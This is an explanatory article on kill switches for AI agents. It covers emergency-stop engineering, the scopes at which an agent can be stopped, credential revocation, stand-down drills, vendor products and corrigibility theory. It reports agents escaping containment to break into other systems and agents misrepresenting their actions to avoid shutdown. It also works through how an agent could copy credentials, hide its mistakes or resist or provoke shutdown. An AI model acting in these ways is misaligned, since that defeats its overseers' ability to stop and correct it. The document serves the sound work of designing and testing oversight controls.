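# Kill switches for AI systems: stopping one application and stopping agents across a network

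## What a kill switch is, and what it must stop in an AI agent

A kill switch is a mechanism outside a system's normal operation that halts the system in an emergency. Factories, trains and lawnmowers have had them for decades. The phrase became common in AI policy in 2026, mostly because of agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gulf News describes the incident as a real failure of control, and it is one reason legislators and security companies now talk about kill switches for AI.

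People use "kill switch" to mean different things. A finance team that ends a misbehaving program on its own server has used a kill switch, and so has an AI company that withdraws a model from every customer at once. Some people use the term for a stop that would reach every copy of an agent on the internet, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

### The emergency stop and the dead man's switch

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describing a factory kill switch: "it's one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines in the factory." ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, sets further requirements. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. The stop must stay in force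 until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

The stop must also not create new dangers. For example, a magnetic chuck grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If the emergency stop cut power to the chuck, the piece could fly loose, so the chuck stays on. Engineers aim for what they call a safe state, in which the system can remain halted without causing further harm.

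Two other ideas from machinery are useful for AI. ISO uses "span of control" for the predetermined section of machinery that a given stop button governs. Where machines work together, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that the stop controls can also halt related equipment whose continued running may be dangerous. The regulation also requires that any energy left in the circuits after someone cuts the supply can drain away without risk to people. For an AI agent, the related equipment corresponds to the services it is connected to, and the leftover energy corresponds to the work it has already queued.

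One ISO requirement is much harder to apply to AI. The designer must settle the consequences of a stop in advance, so that the person at the button does not have to weigh them. Nobody has done this for a widely used AI model, so whoever stops one has to consider the consequences first. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) that business processes built on a model could break overnight if it suddenly became unavailable.

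A dead man's switch reverses the arrangement, so the machine runs only while a signal keeps arriving. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and if the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. But something else may keep the signal going. In a crash south of Sydney in 2003, the driver had died of a heart attack and the weight of his body held the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore also sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake unless the driver responds.

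Nitzberg suggested to Hall a dead man's switch for AI, in which each data-centre chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. People who wanted to stop an AI would not have to find or reach the machine. But the mechanism would have to be built into the chip beforehand, and a faulty connection would halt harmless work too. Expiring credentials are a simpler method that already exists. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends giving them to agents. A credential is a key, token or session that lets an agent use a service. Expiry works like a dead man's switch only if a person or a separate system renews the credentials, because an agent that can renew its own could keep its access without anyone's approval.

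### What an agent consists of

An AI model is a large file of numbers. It produces output only while a computer runs it, a process called inference. Running a large model takes expensive chips, so a company that wants an agent often rents inference from a provider over the internet.

The company then needs a harness, which is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions it chooses. The two work in a loop:

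1. The harness sends the model a text containing the task, the instructions and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model returns text that names an action, such as "open this attachment".
3. The harness carries out the action through a tool, which may be a program on the same machine or a service run by another company. If the service asks for proof of identity, the harness presents a credential.
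4. The harness adds the result to the text and starts again.

Breaking the loop anywhere stops the agent from acting, because the agent needs inference to produce each action and the harness to carry it out.

Other parts of an agent are outside the loop and remain after the loop is stopped. Many agents have a memory, stored in files or a database, that lets a new run continue from where the old one ended. Scheduled jobs may start a new run every hour. By the time someone tries to stop the agent, it has usually also affected other systems by sending messages, altering records, or giving instructions that another company's computers are still carrying out. Whatever continues after a stop is called residual activity.

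No single party controls all of this. Usually the provider controls the model and the inference service, while the company that runs the agent controls the harness, the memory and the schedule. Tools may belong to anyone. The company holds the credentials, but the service that issued them can revoke them. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the company can run inference itself without the provider.

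The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took this division into account in interim advice of August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and warns that ending the AI process may not be enough. They may also have to restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC wants organisations to keep the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separate where they can, which makes it easier to cut one without relying on the others.

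Typing "stop" to an agent does not guarantee that it stops, because in this loop the harness only adds the word to the text it sends to the model, and what happens next depends on the model's output. The model will often acknowledge the message and take no further action, but nothing forces it to. Instructions can also drop out of a long task. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that an agent may lose important constraints when the harness compresses the text to save space, and tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. Ending the harness's process is a real control, because the operating system stops executing the program whatever the model would have produced. A stop button in a chat window might end the process or merely send a message. Even a real control can fail if the agent has enough access to disable it, so the switch must be somewhere the agent's credentials do not reach.

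### How wide a stop can be

*AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible switches by the layer of technology at which they act. Each layer has an "intervention owner", the party technically able to carry out the shutdown, who need not be the developer or owner of the AI system. The action at each layer can be narrow or blunt. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

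The ladder below orders stops by how much they usually reach.

| Scope | What the stop reaches | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to the model or to a tool | Whoever runs the harness; the service that receives the call |
| Session | One run of the agent, with its remaining steps | The user or the organisation running the agent |
| Agent | Every run of one agent in one organisation's setup | The organisation running the agent |
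| Application | All the agents and supporting jobs behind one product or process | The organisation running the application |
| Customer account | All use of a provider's models by one customer | The provider; the customer, by cancelling its own keys |
| Model | All use of one model on the provider's service | The provider |
| Hardware | Everything running on a chip, machine or data centre | The owner or operator of the machines |
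| Network | Every copy of an agent, on anybody's machines | No one party; it takes many providers, network operators and machine owners |

Stops that range from a single request to a whole application are application-level stops, which an organisation can make with controls it already has. Stopping an account or a model is a provider-level stop. The last in the order is a network-wide stop, which is different from cutting one agent's network connection, something an organisation can do itself. Hardware shutdowns have no clear place in this order, because unplugging an office server is narrower than withdrawing a model, while shutting down a data centre can be wider. Who can shut down the hardware depends on who owns the building.

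A wider stop also has drawbacks. Stopping a model takes it away from every customer, including those whose agents were working properly. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies, which tend to depend on the same few models, are the most exposed. A model-level stop also misses copies that other people run independently, because, as Gulf News points out, a provider's control over its own system does not automatically extend to them.

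### Halting, blocking a restart, revoking and undoing

Stopping an AI agent covers four separate actions, and a stop that reaches the right agent can still leave most of them undone. Halting ends what is running now. Blocking a restart keeps a schedule, a supervisor program or an employee from launching the agent again. Revoking access cancels the agent's credentials, so that neither the agent nor anything that has copied them can use them. Undoing repairs the agent's effects, for example by correcting a record or recalling a payment, and is sometimes impossible.

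AI Kill Switch, which the security company CrowdStrike launched in November 2026, shows the separation in practice. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* lists three functions: it terminates an agent, prevents it from starting again and cuts off its network access. Each function is more limited than the product's name suggests. According to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, the product currently stops execution at the gateway, a checkpoint through which an agent's calls pass, and termination on the machine itself is planned for later. It blocks a relaunch only on hosts the administrator has selected, and it cuts off only the customer's own network. None of these functions repairs what the agent has already done elsewhere. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop,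 and knowing it in time.

Stopping an agent can do damage if it leaves work in a bad state. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish report on the views of the security company Check Point, gives the example of a software migration that an agent has half finished. Check Point would rather steer an agent back to its task in most cases and keep the kill switch as a last resort. The company has a commercial interest in steering, but the problem is real, because stopping an agent partway through a migration is not obviously safe.

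### A worked example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company runs an agent on its own server to handle invoices. This example expands on a hypothetical payment case in Gulf News. The agent reads the accounts mailbox hosted by an email company, uses a model hosted by an AI provider, and sends instructions to the bank's payment service. A scheduler on the server starts a new run every hour.

At eleven one morning, an accountant notices that the agent has been paying a fraudster. Two payments have gone through, and the bank has accepted a third for release at five o'clock. The agent has also replaced a real supplier's bank details in the company's records and created a mailbox rule that hides the supplier's complaints.

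| Stop at this scope | What halts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The current call to the model | The run, as soon as the harness makes its next call |
| Session | The rest of this batch of invoices | The scheduler, which starts a new run at noon |
| Agent | All runs, if the company also blocks a restart | The third payment, the mailbox rule and any supporting jobs |
| Application | The agent, the scheduler and the supporting jobs | The third payment and the mailbox rule; the credentials still work |
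| Customer account | Every use the company makes of the provider's models, including unrelated ones | The harness, which may keep retrying or switch to another model if someone configured a backup |
| Model | The same model for every other customer too | The same as above |
| Hardware (the company's server) | The harness, the scheduler and everything else on that server | The mailbox rule and the payment, which sit on other companies' machines |
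| Network | Any copies elsewhere, though here there are none | The third payment and the mailbox rule |

None of the measures in the table stops the third payment, recovers the first two or restores the supplier's details. Only the bank can stop the third payment, and only if someone asks before five. The sensible response is an application-level stop, followed by revoking the mailbox and payment credentials, calling the bank and spending an afternoon checking records. Asking the provider to withdraw the model would disrupt thousands of other users and achieve nothing more for the company.

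If the agent had copied its harness and credentials to a rented server unknown to the company before anyone noticed, ending the process at the office would not stop the copy. Revoking the credentials would still help, because the bank and the email host would refuse the old keys wherever they were used. If the copy called the hosted model through the company's account, the provider could also cut it off. If it ran an open-weight model on the rented server, the provider could not, and stopping it would depend on finding the server and persuading its owner to act.

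Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation makes much the same distinction. He told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, while a global one is almost impossible. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops, company networks and data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Although a local cutoff may be simple, 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested means of shutting down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro.

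A kill switch can stop only the parts of an agent that its holder controls. Anyone assessing a proposed switch therefore needs to know which parts those are, and whether the rest belong to a model provider who can act alone or to many parties who would have to act together.

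## How to stop one agent or one application

An organisation that runs its own agent can usually stop it without anyone else's permission. It can end the harness's process, refuse the agent's calls, cancel its credentials and cut its connections. Each measure on its own leaves something running, so a dependable stop combines several. Most published material on the subject is official guidance and product announcements, which describe how a stop should work but include very little about how well any stop has worked.

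### What governments advise

The most detailed official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote together and published in May 2026. The agencies ask for points of human control throughout an agent's work, though they never use the phrase "kill switch". A person should be able to interrupt a running task, approve certain decisions before the agent acts on them, and audit and reverse the results afterwards. An agent in an uncertain situation should stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

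A stop button achieves little on its own, as one of the agencies' scenarios shows. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look normal and nobody has a reason to press the stop button, even though it would work.

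The UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, followed with its interim advice on 20 August 2026. The agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent and to run every agent in a sandbox, an enclosure that controls which files, machines and networks a program can reach. Turner describes a four-level scale for network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally. A similar scale for hardware runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on a dedicated machine. An organisation near the most restrictive end of both scales has fewer connections to cut in an emergency.

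The NCSC also distinguishes between agents whose actions a person approves one by one, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that run without review. Agents in the last group need an alarm as well as a switch. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an agency statement on the year's incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

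The joint guidance contains no trials of these measures, so it does not prove that they work. The agencies also concede that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical security problems. Their advice is based mostly on long experience with ordinary software, which is a reasonable basis for ending processes and cancelling keys but a weaker one for predicting what an agent will do when some of its calls start to fail.

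### Ending the process and keeping it ended

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its harness's process. Using an account that the agent cannot use, an administrator finds the machine where the agent is running and tells the operating system to end the program. Operating systems commonly offer a normal stop, which lets the program save its work and close, and a forced stop, which prevents it from executing anything more. A faulty harness can fail to respond to the normal stop.

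Ending one program may not stop others that it started. An agent that can run code might launch a long data export as a separate program, which can continue after the harness stops. If each agent runs in its own container or virtual machine, which isolates a group of programs on a shared computer, the administrator can shut down the whole group at once. The administrator can also freeze the group, which stops it from executing but preserves its memory for investigators. Neither action affects helpers on other machines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may create sub-agents or start secondary tasks in ways that operators cannot always see.

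The agent also has to stay stopped. Companies often run important software under a supervisor, a program that restarts anything that fails. It will restart a deliberately killed agent too, because it can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. A schedule, an incoming email or another agent may also start a new run. The administrator should disable automatic restarts and these other triggers before ending the process, then block the agent's identity so that a launch from any trigger they missed also fails.

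A restart can bring the problem back if the agent's memory still holds the bad plan or the attacker's instruction that caused it. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return the agent to a known good state. Whoever lifts the block should restore that state first.

### Refusing calls at a gateway

A gateway lets an administrator stop an agent without finding its machine. It works in this way:

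1. The harness sends each call to the gateway instead of sending it directly to the tool or the model.
2. The gateway checks which agent the call comes from and looks up the current rules for that agent.
3. It forwards the call or refuses it, and records what it did.

To stop the agent, the administrator changes its rule to "refuse everything". With a narrower rule, the company with the invoice agent could refuse every payment but still let the agent read invoices.

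The gateway can only stop an agent's calls if they have no other route. If the harness can connect directly to the bank, the gateway never receives the call. The company has to configure the network so that the agent's machine can reach only the gateway. The NCSC's advice to deny connections by default and allow only those on a list has this effect.

The gateway must also check permissions on every call. Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and it continues to call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. If an administrator changed the rules at that point, the change would not affect the running agent.

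Refusing a single call doesn't stop the agent, because the harness passes the refusal back to the model, which may then choose another way to reach the same goal. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, says in a company announcement that agents regularly "hit an obstacle, and take actions they were never authorized to take". TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions agents that tried to break into databases after hitting a roadblock on a simple task. If the gateway refuses everything, including calls to the model, the agent can't choose a next step. But a program the agent has already started on its own machine can keep running and delete files it has access to.

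### Revoking credentials

Copied keys outlast the process, so the organisation also has to ask whoever issued each credential to cancel it.

The NCSC includes four types of credential in an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage: API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and authenticated sessions. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to a service. An OAuth grant is a user's permission for software to act in an account. An SSH key gives access to another computer, and an authenticated session is a login that is still open. An administrator has to cancel each type in a different place, and changing a password may not end an open session.

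How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how the service checks credentials. Some services check with the issuer on every call, so they refuse a cancelled credential at the next one. Others accept a signed token and verify its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even when the issuer is offline, but a cancelled token keeps working until it expires.

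If a service never checks whether a token has been cancelled, a copied token keeps working after the process has ended, until it expires. A copy that can make *r* calls a minute and has *L* minutes left can make up to *r* × *L* more calls. At 20 calls a minute, for example, a token with an hour left allows up to 1,200 more calls, while one with five minutes left allows up to 100. Real token lifetimes and call rates vary widely.

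| Token lifetime | Most calls after the process ends, at 20 a minute | Renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 1,440 |

If the stop comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average number of calls made after the stop is half the maximum. If the service checks for cancelled tokens once a minute, the maximum falls to about 20 calls, whatever the token's lifetime.

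Short token lifetimes don't limit what an agent does before it is stopped. If staff take half an hour to notice a problem, the agent has already made 600 calls. Even the 100 calls that a five-minute token allows after the stop can be a lot if each one is a payment, so it also makes sense for the bank or the gateway to limit an agent's payments per minute. With a limit of two per minute, the token allows ten payments.

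The calculation fails if the copy can renew its own token. Many systems issue short-lived tokens to whoever holds a longer-lived secret, so an intruder who has copied that secret can keep requesting new ones. The organisation must cancel the secret too. The six agencies recommend that credentials expire when a job is complete and that agents be forbidden from changing their own privileges. They also recommend that when one agent gives another access, the access has an expiry time and the system records who granted what. An administrator can then use that record to cancel access the agent gave to others, which might otherwise remain after the agent is stopped.

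Like a dead man's switch, permissions that lapse unless renewed can also stop agents that are doing useful work. If the service that issues five-minute tokens fails, every agent that depends on it loses access within five minutes. An organisation that chooses very short token lifetimes has to be sure its agents can lose access at any moment without leaving problems behind.

The NCSC suggests another arrangement, in which the agent never holds the credential. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service, adds the credential to each request. The agent can use the service but has no credential to copy, so a duplicate of it on a rented server could not prove its identity. To stop the agent, an administrator configures the proxy to stop adding the credential. This arrangement protects much better against copies than against bad decisions by the agent, which can still misuse the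 service through the proxy until the administrator does this.

### Cutting the network and the model

An administrator can isolate the agent's machine or container with a firewall rule that drops its traffic. This cuts off every remote tool, including any that nobody listed, and keeps data from leaving. It doesn't stop work on the machine itself or requests that other companies have already accepted.

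If the administrators and the agent share one connection, dropping its traffic to stop the agent also locks out the administrators during the emergency and interrupts the flow of logs. The management connection therefore needs a separate route. Logs should be stored where the agent cannot alter them, and the six agencies also advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

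An organisation can cut an agent off from inference by blocking the route to the model provider or revoking its own API key for the model. The agent then cannot choose new actions, but it may still carry out earlier ones. A model can return a script with hundreds of commands in a single response, and the harness can run the whole script without contacting the model again. Cutting off inference therefore works best when the organisation also ends the agent's process.

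If an organisation runs an open-weight model on the same computer as the agent, a firewall rule cannot separate them. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) points out that tools which watch only the network "go blind" when an agent uses a local model, because its requests to the model never cross the network. This is correct, although CrowdStrike benefits from the argument because it sells software that runs on the machine itself. The same problem can arise at the top level of the NCSC's scale, where the agent has a local model and no external network. If the model runs on its own server, the administrator can shut it down independently.

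### What commercial switches do

Several companies sell these mechanisms as products. CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. Before the launch, Shipley, a CrowdStrike executive, told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch, at least in the form customers might expect.

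The CrowdStrike release gives no date for the planned ability to terminate agents on the endpoint (the laptop or server where the agent runs). The delay matters most for agents that do their damage locally, because refusing their calls does not end their process. The two announcements also differ on how widely an agent is blocked from relaunching. In one, the block applies only to a chosen host or group of hosts, while in the other, it applies across the organisation.

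CrowdStrike's newer products also use hooks, which are checks inside the agent's own software. They cover widely used agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. The company says hooks cannot catch every action an agent takes, so it recommends combining them with checks on the machine and its network traffic.

Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a switch that revokes one agent's entitlements and leaves other agents working. Each agent has its own entitlements, and a record called an AI Blueprint maps them to a person responsible for that agent. JetStream says the action is reversible and that the system logs who took it and when. Reversibility makes it easier to stop an agent on suspicion alone. However, the switch's precision depends on the Blueprint being complete. If an agent has found a password in a forgotten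 file, revoking its official entitlements doesn't disable the password.

TechRadar also lists kill switches from Straiker and Trust3 AI. Straiker's can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

These accounts all come from the sellers. CrowdStrike's release includes praise from a customer but no measurements, and the JetStream announcement, as Help Net Security reports it, includes neither a stopping time nor a result from an outside tester. Until such results appear, buyers have good reason to treat the products as plausible designs and test them on their own agents.

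### Work that is half finished

Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment to the bank, and two seconds later an administrator ends its process, before the agent has marked the invoice as paid. When somebody restarts the agent the next morning, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again.

Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades. The agent can attach a unique reference to each payment, so that the bank rejects a second instruction with the same reference. Inside a single database, a program can group several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. A program can't group changes this way across the bank, the email host and the company's accounts, so the organisation has to decide in advance how to reverse each step of work that involves more than one of them. The six agencies recommend human approval before steps that nobody can reverse.

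Two kinds of stop are useful. An orderly stop lets the agent finish its current step before halting, which suits the half-finished software migration that Check Point worries about. An immediate stop halts the agent mid-step, which is better if the step is a payment to a fraudster. Designers can make the choice easier by dividing work into small steps that each end in a safe state. If a migration moves one customer's records at a time, for example, an immediate stop disrupts at most one customer.

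### Whether a person or a program should trigger the stop

An authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's switch. A person can consider what a stop would break, but deciding takes time. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute will make 300 more while an administrator takes 15 minutes to decide. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends, and argues that someone has to be able to stop it "without a meeting". To do that, the person on duty needs both the access and the authority to act alone.

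Automatic triggers remove the delay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal for its own systems is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But when harmful runs are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the detector is very good. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which one is harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it will stop about one harmful run and ten harmless ones, so only about 9% of its stops will be justified.

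The harm done by ten needless stops a day depends on what they interrupt. Restarting a report-writing agent takes a few minutes. In a hospital or a factory the harm could be much greater. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in critical environments the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He was speaking of automated cyber defence in general, but the warning applies equally to an automatic kill switch. An attacker who learns what triggers the switch can also use it to shut down a company's agents.

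A sensible compromise is to let programs take mild, reversible measures and leave drastic ones to people. The NCSC has proposed something similar for cyber defence. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, describes a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is and automating the least risky first. He adds that researchers still need better ways to prove that an action is low-risk. The joint guidance also allows some automation, including monitors that pause an agent and rules that cut its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For the invoice agent, a program could suspend payments as soon as a supplier's bank details change, and an accountant could then decide whether to shut down the whole application.

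### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

Check Point makes a reasonable case that it is usually better to steer an agent back to its task than to stop it. Many agents go wrong only because they misinterpreted something, and correcting them wastes less work than abandoning the job. A company that stops its agents for every small error will probably soon give up using either the switch or the agents.

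But a correction is more text for the model, so it has the same weakness the NCSC sees in prompting. If an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's mailbox, the model may follow those instead. A halt signal that outsiders place in a web page also works only if the model obeys it. The six agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down, so the agent's own reply is not good evidence that the correction worked.

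Steering is therefore safest when an administrator can also end the agent's process. The administrator can pause the agent, remove its access to payments, correct the instruction and let it continue while checking the bank's records. If the same mistake appears again, the administrator ends the process. Trying a correction first has little benefit when the agent has already paid a fraudster or started attacking other systems.

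### The stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders a working agent to stop and then checks what is still happening. The six agencies ask organisations to test their incident procedures, and a drill is a simple way to do this for a kill switch. It would also give a company a tested way to stop an agent, which most respondents to the Kiteworks survey lacked.

For the invoice agent, a drill might go like this:

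1. The company connects the agent to a test account at the bank and gives it a batch of invoices. It queues a payment for later, leaves the hourly schedule switched on and has the agent start a separate program.
2. A tester copies one of the agent's tokens to another machine, which uses it to make a harmless call every few seconds.
3. The person on duty receives an alert and stops the agent, using only the access and instructions that person would have on an ordinary day.
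4. The testers note the last successful call at the email host, the model provider and the bank. They take these times from the services' own records, because the agent's log ends when the agent does.
5. They wait until after the next scheduled run and after the token's expiry time, looking for any new activity.
6. They restart the agent and check whether it pays anything twice.

The drill should measure the time from the order to stop until the agent's access ends. Suppose the duty officer gives the order at 10:00 and the process ends at 10:01, but a copied token keeps working until 10:41. The stop took 41 minutes, although the screen showed the agent as stopped after one. At 20 calls a minute, an intruder with that token could have made 800 calls after the process ended. The company might shorten the token's life, or have the bank check for cancelled tokens, and then repeat the drill.

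The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run experiments in office hours first, and wait until their controls have proved effective before running them at night or on weekends. A drill at night would test whether the duty officer can find the switch and feels authorised to use it.

A drill is a limited test because the testers arrange the alert and already know which agent to stop and where they put the copied token. In a real incident, detecting the problem and finding the agent and any copied tokens may be the hardest parts. The agent in a drill also has no particular reason to resist. The six agencies recommend separate, regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, and an organisation with a powerful agent needs these too.

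### What has to be in place beforehand

An application-level stop depends on preparations that are hard to make during an emergency. The organisation needs a complete inventory of its agents, because it cannot stop an agent it does not know exists. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted register, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on it. Without that last step, the register does nothing about unknown agents. CrowdStrike and other security companies sell tools that look for "shadow" agents, which employees have set up without approval.

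Each agent also needs its own identity. If five agents share a key, cancelling it stops all five, so an administrator who knows this will hesitate to cancel it. If an agent works through an employee's account, the logs cannot separate its actions from the employee's. The joint guidance therefore calls for each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and the NCSC's advice calls for an identity distinct from those of people and machines. Shipley told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike could have given a separate identifier to each of the more than 1,000 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, which would have kept them from working together on systems they had no right to use. This is the company's own claim, and its product was not tested in that incident.

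Every route from the agent to its tools and model must pass through a point the organisation controls. An otherwise careful design can fail because of one forgotten connection, such as one through a test server with open internet access.

Finally, there must be no copies elsewhere. This is the hardest condition to check, because an inventory covers only the organisation's own machines and a copy could be on anyone's. The organisation can make copying less useful by keeping credentials in a proxy, and it can search its services' records for calls that carry the agent's identity but come from an unfamiliar address. Outsiders may notice a stray copy first. The NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that lead back to the owner and adding identifying details to outgoing messages. Outsiders who see the agent misbehaving then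 know whom to contact, although a copy that has changed its address and dropped those details will be much harder to trace.

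## Theory: when an agent has reason to let itself be switched off

An organisation's controls over its own agent work only if the agent does not disable or bypass them. Since about 2015, theorists have studied whether designers could build an agent that has no reason to do either. They use the term corrigibility for an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

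Most of these theoretical models treat an agent as a program that assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that it assigns the first a higher number. Agents built on language models may not work this way, so the theorems describe what would follow if those agents did.

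### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. If the invoice agent's utility is the number of invoices it pays, it gains nothing while it is off, so any way of staying on that takes little time away from paying invoices raises its expected utility.

This argument depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. Staying on might then help with the invoices but serve the agent's goals as a whole less well than being switched off.

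Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a good solution would have to achieve for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its job.

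Rewarding the agent for shutting down works only if the reward is the right size. In a hypothetical case, an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task, but there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button first. The agent can hide its mistakes, which lowers its task score to 9 but cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%. If it gets 2 points for shutting down, it will hide its mistakes, because that is worth 8.3 points on average and working honestly is worth only 6.

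A large reward for shutdown instead gives the agent a reason to provoke it. If the agent gets 20 points for being shut down, honest work earns it 15 on average. But if it can give up one point to misbehave alarmingly enough to raise the chance of shutdown to 90%, misbehaving earns it 18.9. With these numbers, neither trick raises the agent's average score when the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25 points. That range shrinks towards 10 as the agent has to give up fewer points to use the tricks.

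Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that shutting down is always worth as much to the agent as carrying on. They proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up even a little reward to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up even a little reward to make sure the systems it builds can be shut down. If it writes software to run machinery on a building site, it will leave out the shutdown function whenever that saves a little effort.

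The method also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The method sets the shutdown reward equal to what the agent expects when nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore values the arm at 10 points and builds it, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

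Even defining "shut down" is difficult. An agent that immediately stops controlling heavy machinery may endanger people nearby, while one that first dismantles everything it has started may need to stay on for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved this problem of finding a safe state, or the shutdown problem as a whole.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried making the agent uncertain about its goal. Their agent aims at whatever a person wants but does not know exactly what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information. The agent has three options:

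- It can act at once, bypassing the switch. The result is worth *U* to the person, and *U* may be positive or negative.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

A rational person who knows *U* allows the action only if *U* is positive. Waiting therefore yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

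E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the better of acting at once and switching off. If the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 6, because the person blocks the action when it is worth −10.

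People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the good cases contribute 6(1 − *e*) and the bad ones −4*e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes the person can make before waiting stops paying:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
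|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

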